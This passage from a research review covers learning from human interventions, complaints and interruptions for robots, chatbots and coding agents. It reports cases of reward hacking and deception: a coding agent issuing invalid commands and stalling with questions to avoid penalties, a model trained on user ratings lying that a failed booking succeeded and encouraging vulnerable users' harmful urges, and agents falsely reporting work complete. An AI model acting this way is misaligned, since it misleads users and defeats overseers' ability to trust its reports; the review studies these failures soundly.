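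A simpler option is to leave out the robot's behaviour just before people step in. Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job*, is a form of behavioural cloning that needs no task reward. It sorts every recorded step into one of four groups and changes how much each group contributes to training.

Human interventions make up half of the training mixture, however rare they were in the recordings. Demonstrations keep their original share. The last 15 robot actions before each takeover get zero weight, and the robot's other actions make up the rest of the mixture. Liu and colleagues chose 15 actions because their operator took about two seconds to react to a mistake. The original shares in the example below are invented.

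| Type of step | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Human intervention | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 77% | 40% | 0.52 |

Sirius therefore partly accounts for late reactions, while RLIF relies on reinforcement learning to handle them. However, Sirius only stops the robot from copying its mistakes and does not teach it to avoid them. It also gives the most weight to the corrections, which the eight supervisors often got wrong.

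After three rounds of practice and retraining, Sirius beat the best earlier method by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware, where the robot inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Removing any group's special treatment made the policy worse, as did giving interventions much more or less than half of the mixture. The hardware results come from one trained policy per method, with 32 attempts each, and a single operator supervised each task. That operator may have been better at correcting the robot than the participants in the later study.

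Liu and colleagues also looked at which recordings a robot can discard. On a simulated assembly task, they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded attempts and compared five ways of choosing them. Keeping the attempts with the most human intervention worked as well as keeping everything, or better, and the policy learned twice as fast. The other four did worse. This is good evidence that interventions happen where there is most to learn, even when the corrections are clumsy.

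### Modelling the decision to step in

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) also tried to learn from the moments when people leave the robot alone. If a person could have taken over and didn't, the robot was probably doing well enough. To turn this into training data, they needed a model of how people decide whether to step in.

Their model starts from the fact that a person usually has to decide before seeing what the robot does next. The person therefore compares their own action with what they expect from the robot. If a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, they are likely to step in because they predict a collision. If the jar is plastic, they may not bother. The probability of stepping in is

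Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

where Q(s, a) is the value of the person's own action, Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. As an invented example, let c be 1. If the person thinks that their action is better by 3 because the jar is glass, they step in with probability Φ(2), or 98%. With a plastic jar and a difference of 1, the probability is 50%. If they expect the robot to do exactly as well as they would, it is 16%.

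The model needs no separate reward function. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions with higher probability, according to a standard formula. Under that formula, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the program can calculate it from a policy. The program trains two neural networks together: the robot's new policy, which also stands in for what the person would do, and a model of the person's mental picture of the robot. It adjusts the networks both when the person takes over and when they don't.

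Using MILE, a real robot arm learning to fit an eight-sided block through a hole reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while three methods based on imitation struggled to improve. The arm's initial policy had already been trained on 120 human recordings. The simulated tests are less convincing, because the simulated people decided when to step in using the same formula that MILE assumes. With ten real participants, the formula predicted takeovers better than either an ordinary neural network or always predicting that nobody would step in.

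The formula depends only on the current situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers, which is roughly what the eight supervisors did. This matters more for MILE than for methods that ignore silence, because if someone watches a robot struggle for three seconds before helping, MILE treats most of that time as approval.

### Late and inconsistent timing

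People also disagree with themselves about when to step in. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is 33 actions on RLIF's real arm, at ten actions a second. RLIF could therefore penalize very different actions for the same mistake, depending on when the operator reacted.

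(The operators had already seen each failure by the second viewing, so they may have been less consistent than they would be with a live robot, if they learned to anticipate it. They were also not controlling anything, and a real risk of damage might make people more decisive.)

GAINS learns the range of total rewards that may follow an action, because inconsistent interventions make that range wider. It doesn't try to estimate how late each reaction was. The robot earns 10 points for success and loses 1 point before each takeover. GAINS estimates 25 values across the range, from the worst outcomes to the best, whereas an ordinary value function would estimate only the average. It uses the lower values to choose actions during training.

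For example, suppose one action always leads to a total of 6, while another leads to 10 half the time and 4 the rest. The second has the higher average, 7, but its worse half averages only 4. If GAINS compares actions by their worse halves, it picks the first. This makes the robot cautious wherever people have sometimes stepped in, even if they often didn't.

In the simulated tests, real operators decided when to intervene, but trained expert policies provided the corrections. This design is useful because poor steering by the operators cannot explain the results. On a box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time and RLIF 50%, although Zhang and colleagues had also given RLIF the success reward. On a real arm, GAINS learned in 35 to 60 minutes to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success.

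It is less clear that GAINS does better because it handles inconsistent timing. When Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the box task, choosing actions without the caution lowered success by 13.4%. Removing a technical change that helped the program learn from the large success reward lowered success by 30.7%, and that change has little to do with when people step in. A direct test would add known delays to the interventions and check whether they hurt GAINS less than RLIF.

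The same experiments also give some evidence that the hovering problem occurs with human timing. Zhang and colleagues ran RLIF in its original form, without a success reward, on a cabinet-opening task. For the first 3,000 steps, it did about as well as the version with that reward. Its performance then fell sharply, which they attribute to the robot learning mainly to avoid interventions. This is only one task, but it is a useful addition to the lunar lander experiments, in which formulas decided when to stop the craft.

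Another response to unreliable supervisors is to automate most of their work. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a second program to decide when a real robot arm needs help. The program can leave the arm's policy in control, guide the arm back to a path from a successful demonstration, or run a scripted routine for the task. It receives a small penalty for giving help, and it sometimes withholds help to test how much the arm has learned.

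Across five tasks, a person had to control the arm 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and the success rate rose from 84% to 90%. But if people hardly step in, the robot learns almost nothing from them about how they want the job done. This is fine for inserting a USB plug, where only success matters, but would be less suitable for learning how close an arm may pass to somebody's wine glass.

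### Corrections in espresso making and laundry

The largest use of corrections among these systems is in π∗0.6, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Demonstrations alone can get such a robot to succeed about half the time, according to the company, but making it reliable and fast is much harder. The training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations with human corrections and the robot's own practice (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025).

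The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of one task. The robot next attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert operator who can take over. People label each attempt a success or a failure. A separate network, the value function, learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain until success. It gives failed attempts a very low value.

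RECAP uses this estimate to judge the robot's actions by their advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. Each step costs 1 point, and the program looks 50 steps ahead, or about a second:

A = −50 + V(s_{t+50}) − V(s_t)

Suppose the robot is folding a box and has an estimated 3,000 steps left, so V is −3,000. If the estimate is 2,940 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,940 + 3,000 = 10, because the robot has made 60 steps of progress in 50. If it instead drops the label and the estimate rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250. The advantage is similar to the measure of progress that best predicted when the eight supervisors would step in.

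The program then labels every action in the training data "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent behaviour counts as positive. The model learns to imitate all of the data, good and bad, with these labels as part of its input, so the robot can learn from its failures. When the robot is working, the input contains the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with that label instead of copying the failures.

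Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. Almost a third of the takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study moved the robot further from success, so this would be a poor assumption for those participants. Physical Intelligence's operators were experts and may have done better, but Amin and colleagues warn that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

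RECAP also makes no direct use of the decision to step in. A takeover itself carries no penalty, and the robot's actions before it count as negative only if the value function estimates too little progress. In this respect, RECAP is closer to HG-DAgger than to RLIF, because it learns from the person's corrections but not directly from the decision to take over.

The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes for use in a factory. Its success rate was above 90% on every main task except folding varied laundry. The table compares the final model with the version that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet practised.

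| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Completed tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by about 50% |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

On varied laundry and espresso, the failure rate also fell by about half. These large gains on long, messy tasks show that corrections can be part of a system that does useful work. It is unclear how much the corrections contributed, because Amin and colleagues did not train the same model with and without them.

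The T-shirt result shows that practice can substantially improve performance without corrections. The three tasks with corrections improved more, but they were also harder and had more room for improvement. The number of attempts differed too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the corrections.

In another experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of training, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning "without any intervention data", but the appendix lists 280 and 378 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. Unless one of these statements is a mistake, the result cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of correction.

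Amin and colleagues expect, plausibly, that corrections will fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while practice will improve details such as speed. They left corrections out of the T-shirt task because the robot was already almost as fast as the person who had demonstrated it, so it was hard for anyone to step in and do better.

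## Corrections and interruptions by users of chatbots and coding agents

People also step in when software makes mistakes. They rephrase a question that a chatbot misunderstood, type "that's wrong", undo an edit, or stop a coding agent, an AI program that changes files and runs commands for a programmer. Most do this only to get their work done, so the feedback is implicit, like grabbing the joystick. People give explicit feedback when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, since they do so only to rate an answer.

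Logs of users correcting and interrupting chatbots and coding agents are far larger than any robot dataset. Users who type a complaint also often say what was wrong, which a flinch cannot convey. Learning from this kind of feedback is a fairly old idea. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) describes a system that learned from a teacher's replies, with crowd workers writing the feedback.

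### Finding complaints in the logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two public collections of chatbot conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). WildChat's users got free access to the models behind ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS's users were mostly comparing chatbots. The team read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback. The four kinds were rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing. Praise was rare, and more than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback.

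The team used GPT-4o-mini to label a million conversations because there were too many to label by hand. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback there was. By the team's count, 271 of 327 follow-up messages (83%) contained feedback. If those figures cover the same messages, flagging messages at random would have been right more often than GPT-4o-mini was. The team's training experiments relied on its labels, so some of the noise they found probably came from the labelling rather than from the users.

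*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat. About 27% were first requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% tried the same request again with some feedback, 5% repeated it without any, and 1% expressed praise. A system that learned only from praise would therefore miss nearly all the feedback that users give.

Coding logs also record what happened to the work afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers agreed to share. Users saved about 59% of the agents' code to their projects' histories and discarded about 30%. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back with a message in 45.7%.

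The second figure depends heavily on what counts as pushback. Baumann and colleagues included reports of failure, but a user who pastes in an error message may only be taking the next step in debugging. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted more strictly. They had a language model search 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent did. A second pass checked whether quotations from the log supported each episode, and it rejected 46% of the episodes. The model had repeatedly applied its own idea of how an agent should behave when the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Two experts then judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

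This left fewer than one episode per session, while the SWE-chat figures imply roughly six pushback messages per session. One episode can cover several messages, and many of Tang's sessions were shorter, but a designer who chose the looser definition could still easily get a training signal several times as large and much noisier.

### Who interrupts, and why

Interruptions are easier to find than complaints because the software records the key press. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. People who had used it for 750 sessions also let it act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

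Experienced users' interruption rate was four percentage points higher than beginners', a relative increase of 80%, though The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners approving each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. It says experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

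If each interruption carried a penalty of −1, as in RLIF, the agent would lose almost twice as much per turn with experienced users as with less experienced ones, even if it served both groups equally well. Its score would also fall as its users gained experience.

Many interruptions are not reactions to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. So at least 19% (the last two groups) were not reactions to an error, and the largest group combines the agent's mistakes with information the user had left out. Unlike Kendall's safety driver, a user who presses a stop key can't indicate that the agent did nothing wrong.

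### From a complaint to a training example

The simplest way to use these messages is to make answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. Liu and colleagues tried this on two small language models. One improved, and the other barely changed or got worse, depending on the test. Part of the problem was that some users praised chatbots for going along with improper requests.

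A complaint also contains information about how to improve the answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each complaint and write a new answer to the original question, then trained the small models to imitate these new answers. As a control, GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions without seeing the complaints. The table shows the results with WildChat data. The easier test, MT-Bench, has 80 short questions, and the harder one, WildBench, has longer requests from real users.

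| Answers used for training | Vicuna, easier test | Mistral, easier test | Vicuna, harder test | Mistral, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on the easier test but hurt on the harder one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder test contains clear, complete requests, and that training on complaints makes a model less likely to stick to what the user wrote. This seems plausible, because the model learns to answer the first message as if it had already read the second, and so learns to guess at wishes the user hasn't yet expressed.

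Jin and colleagues had a model revise its own answers using users' complaints, then trained it to prefer each revision to the original. This turns a correction into a comparison, although the user never compared the two answers. A language model standing in for the user preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Training on revisions made without the complaints raised the rate to 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for less than a third of the gain.

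The revisions also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a separate reward model scored below the original, then used another filter to remove low-quality examples. The gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. They also report better performance on mathematics and science questions, but there a program, rather than users, pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

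Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with both the detector and the rewriting. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for yes or no only. The program shows the same model this objection in advance and recalculates how probable it finds each token, or piece of text, in its original answer. The training signal for token i is

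A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

where x is the conversation so far, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the answer before it and o is the user's next message. As an invented example, suppose the objection lowers the probability of a comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.06. The signal for the comma is then log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.9, its signal is +0.6. The method therefore assigns credit within a single answer, which a penalty on the whole answer cannot do. If the next message is unrelated, the probabilities should hardly change and the model should learn little from it.

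Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations, with mostly modest gains. One model's win rate on a standard test of helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but that model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

The method still uses the user's next message to infer what the first answer should have been. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained on this exchange might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. They had a language model check real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest may help adapt a model to one person, but they are a poor basis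 for changing a model that millions of people share.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback, once personal complaints are removed, is more useful than Liu's results suggest, and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model repaired 43% of these answers without feedback and 78% with it. A larger model went from 86% to 96%. But when the larger model fixed an error only with feedback, a judge comparing its two versions preferred the corrected one only 55% of the time.

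On real complaints, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems when it was given the feedback and 70% when it wasn't. This result is weaker because the test checked whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a writer who has read it. The automatic verdicts also agreed only slightly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). Judges who couldn't see the complaint don't fully explain Liu's results. Even when Liu's reward model was given the complaint, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time.

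### Live training on edits that people keep

Old logs are also limited because a user's message responds to what the agent did at the time, so it may make no sense after a new agent has done something else. The experiments that played old EEG recordings to a simulated arm had the same limitation. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) works around this limitation by building a simulated user from each recorded session. The simulated user keeps a list of what the real user wanted and what would have made them object, and uses it to react to the new agent. When one agent avoided the actions that the real user had objected to and another repeated them, the first did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, with 14 ties. However, in about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

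A company with enough users can collect new reactions from them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used this approach to train its Tab feature, which suggests the programmer's next edit for them to accept or ignore. A high acceptance rate is a poor target by itself, because a model can reach it by suggesting only obvious edits. One remedy is to penalize rejected suggestions. If an accepted suggestion earned 3 points, a rejected one lost 1, and staying silent scored 0, the model would maximize its expected score by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was above 25%.

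Cursor began using live user reactions to train its full coding agent, Composer, in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company deploys a version of the agent, converts users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and tests it for faults. A new version can be ready every five hours. In a comparison test with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, and they are only limited evidence that the code improved, because the measures are close to what the training rewards.

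The agent also gamed the signal twice. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the other case, the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The lander similarly hovered to avoid being stopped. The company noticed that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need their work done will complain. This argument holds when an agent stops editing, but users cannot complain about faults they cannot see.

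### What a follow-up or a silence can mean

The same follow-up could mean that the agent made an error, the user changed their mind or the first request was unclear. In Tang's study, 27% of the episodes involved an agent misreading what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. Penalizing this guess may be reasonable if the agent should have asked, but the log does not show whether another developer would have been happy with endless scrolling. Users seem to change their goals less often. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions.

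Silence is harder to interpret, because satisfied users and users who have given up both stop typing. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a classifier to identify sessions that ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. These made up 19% of novices' troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. A system that treated silence as approval would therefore make its worst mistakes with novices, who most need help.

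Approval can also be poor evidence that a user has checked a request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, but at that rate some users must be approving them without reading.

Researchers have suggested ways to learn from users who say nothing. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes predicting what people do next, such as buying, returning or cancelling something, because even a customer who gives up politely doesn't buy. These actions can also reveal errors that the user could not see at first, though only after a delay. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses readers' mouse and eye movements to judge a chatbot's answers. Its reward model needs those movements as input, so people must read the new answers in every round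 of training.

Users also stay silent when they believe a false report, so the failure would look like a success in the log. In 23% of Tang's episodes, the agent had misdescribed its own work, for instance by calling an unfinished task complete, and these are only the cases that developers caught.

### Influencing the person who judges

A model trained on users' reactions can improve its score by changing what users believe. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user.

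In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

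Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change, since the model behaved well with nearly everybody. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies but led the model to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

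The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward them. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also contained hints that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints.

Later evidence from real products is less dramatic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. The company said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, along with other changes. This supports the worry about training on user approval, but it does not show that the model singled out vulnerable people. Cursor's agent exploited gaps in how the company collected and scored its data, which it could do without misleading anyone. Tang and colleagues found that false reports made up a growing share of episodes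 even as the overall rate of problems fell, but their data cannot show whether training on user reactions caused this.

Williams's experiment used approval as the signal, and its result applies only partly to error signals, but the booking case applies almost unchanged. A model that loses points whenever a user types "that's wrong" also gains by hiding a failure, because users can't object to an error they don't know about. The same is true if the model loses points for a user's brain response or flinch.

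Training on complaints is probably less likely than training on thumbs-up ratings to make a model encourage harmful urges. The model had to please the user to get a thumbs-up, but it can avoid a complaint by not annoying them, and a bland answer may be enough. But some users will object to any refusal, and penalizing the model for objections would teach it to give in to them. The model might also learn to target users in a different way. If novices miss more errors than experts do, and the model can tell them apart, it might take less care with novices. None of these studies tested that.

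In the booking case, the computer had a record of the failed booking that the user did not have. A designer can use such records to penalise a failure whether or not anyone complains. For errors that leave no record, it would help if experts checked a random sample of sessions in which the user did not object, separately for novices and experienced users.

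## Reactions beside comparisons and demonstrations: information, noise and gaming

Whether reactions are worth collecting depends on what else people could provide in the same time. Someone who wears an EEG cap and watches a robot for an hour could instead compare recorded runs or demonstrate the task. To choose among these options, a designer needs a common scale for reactions, comparisons and demonstrations.

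### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed such a scale. They treat whatever a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people usually pick an option that leads to good robot behaviour. If r is the total reward the person would give to a run, she picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

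where ψ(c) is the run that option c stands for, and the sum covers every available option c′. The number β sets how reliable she is. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

The robot infers r from her choice. It gives each candidate reward function a probability, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that made the choice likely. The EMPATHIC taxi updated its six rankings in much the same way.

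In this model, kinds of feedback differ mostly in their options.

| Feedback | Options | The run each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs on the screen | The run itself |
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have performed | The run itself |
| Stop | Pressing the button | The run so far, then standing still until the end |
| | Leaving the button alone | The run as the robot would have finished it |

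In an invented example, the kitchen robot considers two goals equally likely. If the woman cares about her cups, finishing the current movement is worth −3. If she cares only about speed, it is worth 1. Standing still is worth 0 either way. With β at 1, she has a 95% chance of pressing the button if she cares about cups and a 27% chance if she cares only about speed. If she presses it, the robot's probability that cups matter rises from 50% to 78%. If she doesn't, it falls to 6%.

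The robot therefore changes its belief more when she doesn't press the button than when she does, which is right only if she was watching and could reach it. Jeon and colleagues warn of this danger. The designer knows the options in a comparison because the person saw them on a screen, but with a stop or a demonstration the designer has to guess what the person thought she could do, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong reward.

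### Whether a flinch is a choice

Pressing a stop button is a choice even in a panic, because the person could have left it alone, but flinching is involuntary. A flinch also does not change what the robot does, so it does not correspond to any obvious run of the robot.

The closest case to a flinch that Jeon and colleagues discuss is praise and punishment. Earlier experiments had found that people judge a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as choosing the expected run over the actual one. A designer could treat a flinch the same way, so that its probability rises with r(expected) − r(actual). The formula would then describe how often people react, which can be useful even if they aren't choosing anything.

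The formula fits human reactions poorly in places. If the robot does exactly what the person expected, the expected and actual runs have the same reward, and the formula gives a 50% chance of a flinch. Real people flinch at ordinary movements far less often, so the curve needs an extra constant, like the one for the effort of taking over in MILE. The curve also falls steadily as outcomes get better than expected, whereas surprise grows as outcomes get either better or worse than expected. The robot also cannot observe what the person expected. If an owner no longer reacts when her vacuum jams under the sofa because she is used to it, the robot would infer that she doesn't mind unless it knew she had expected the jam.

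The justification for the formula also doesn't carry over to reflexes. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for an option reasonably close to the best, and they assume as little as possible about how she picks it. A reflex is not an attempt to pick a good option, so the shape of its curve has to be measured, probably separately for each person and sensor. Treating reactions as choices seems acceptable as an approximation, but there is no reason to expect the approximation to hold without calibration.

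A real choice also carries information about the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues point out that if someone switches a robot off when she could have steered it, the robot can infer that steering would have been a worse remedy. The robot cannot infer this from a flinch, because she did not choose to flinch over steering.

Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that each is independent once the goal is known. But a flinch and a stop half a second later usually have the same cause. If the robot in the example treated them as independent and equally strong evidence, its probability that cups matter would rise to 93%, instead of the 78% it would reach by counting them once. If the woman had misjudged the distance to the cup, the robot would have counted her mistake twice.

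### Experiments that compare kinds of feedback

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out how far each kind of feedback narrows down the reward if the person never errs. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the goal. Each piece of feedback rules out the weights under which the person would have chosen differently.

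With five pieces of each kind of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most and stops the least. A single demonstration implies that every step was at least as good as all the alternatives, while a comparison, correction or stop implies only that one run was at least as good as another.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the goal further than the other three kinds, and Larian and colleagues proved that they always do. Demonstrations show which run is best from each starting point but not how the bad ones rank. Stops were again last, because each one compares a run only with a shortened version of itself. If the woman stops the arm just before it hits a cup, the robot learns nothing about how she feels about scratches on the table, unless that run would also have scratched it.

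Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulated grid worlds, where a program chose the most useful next question. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the program had little information about the goal, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

Stops did much better than comparisons in one of Larian's tests, which used grids containing lava. The true reward subtracted 8 points for standing on lava, 2 for standing next to it and 1 per unit of distance from the goal. When the program drew feedback at random, the rewards it learned from stops produced better routes on unfamiliar grids than those it learned from comparisons. The stops clustered at moments when the agent was about to step into lava, and stepping into lava mattered most to the score. Many comparisons were wasted because two randomly chosen runs seldom differed in whether they touched lava.

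This is good evidence that reactions have a real advantage, because they tend to come when something important is happening. A system that asks for comparisons has to find those moments itself, though it often can. When Larian's algorithm chose the grids and the feedback carefully, all four kinds of feedback led to nearly perfect routes, although stops needed 12 different grids on average and demonstrations only 5.5.

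Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the best kind of feedback depends on how many mistakes a person makes. They simulated people with different values of β in grid worlds. Demonstrations gave the most information when the person was reliable, but comparisons gave more when she was close to random. An unreliable demonstrator may produce any of a huge number of runs, most of which would fit almost any goal. A comparison gives her only two options, and the program can choose a pair that helps distinguish between possible goals.

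They also found that overestimating a person's reliability does much more damage than underestimating it. In the kitchen example, a robot that assumed a β of 3 would go from 50 to 95% after one press of the button. If her β was really 1, the evidence supported only 78%. A designer who can't measure reliability should therefore guess low. This probably applies to decoded reactions as well, since a system that treats every flinch as a certain error is assuming a very high β.

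Ghosal and colleagues measured reliability by giving people a known goal and recording how well their feedback matched it, much as an EEG study calibrates its detector on a task with known errors. They tried this with seven people, who had to give demonstrations through slippery controls. Using each person's measured reliability, β, improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the program could also choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

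Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and pushing an object. Alongside ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, they tried descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. The two group-based kinds generally worked best and were robust to noise, though real people might find them hard to give. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage.

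Their results also show that the accuracy of feedback does not reliably predict how well a robot learns from it. A simulated humanoid learned to move almost as well as an expert from a reward that correlated poorly with the true one, while a four-legged robot did badly with a reward that correlated well. Detecting human disapproval accurately therefore does not guarantee that a robot will learn well.

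Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, included stops in a similar study. They did not model stopping as a choice between two runs. Instead, the chance of a stop at each step grows with the accumulated cost of the agent's mistakes:

h = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ_t)

Here Δ_t is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one, τ is the current step, λ is how strict the person is, and ρ makes older mistakes count for less. If every action is 0.2 points worse than the best one, λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, the chance of a stop is 10% at the first step and 48% at the tenth. This model fits the supervisors in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study better than one that judges each action separately, since they mostly waited until progress had stalled.

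Stops gave clear evidence about what to avoid and little about what to do, but they were still useful in combination with other feedback. In one grid world where reward was rare, demonstrations alone scored 95 on a scale where 100 is nearly optimal, and a combination that included stops scored 100. Baur and colleagues also tested the effect, on the grids, of making one kind of feedback much noisier than the program assumes. When the program used all four kinds together, it kept at least 90% of its original performance with noisy comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50% with noisy demonstrations. This supports using an unreliable signal as a supplement, as Cui and colleagues recommended for facial reactions.

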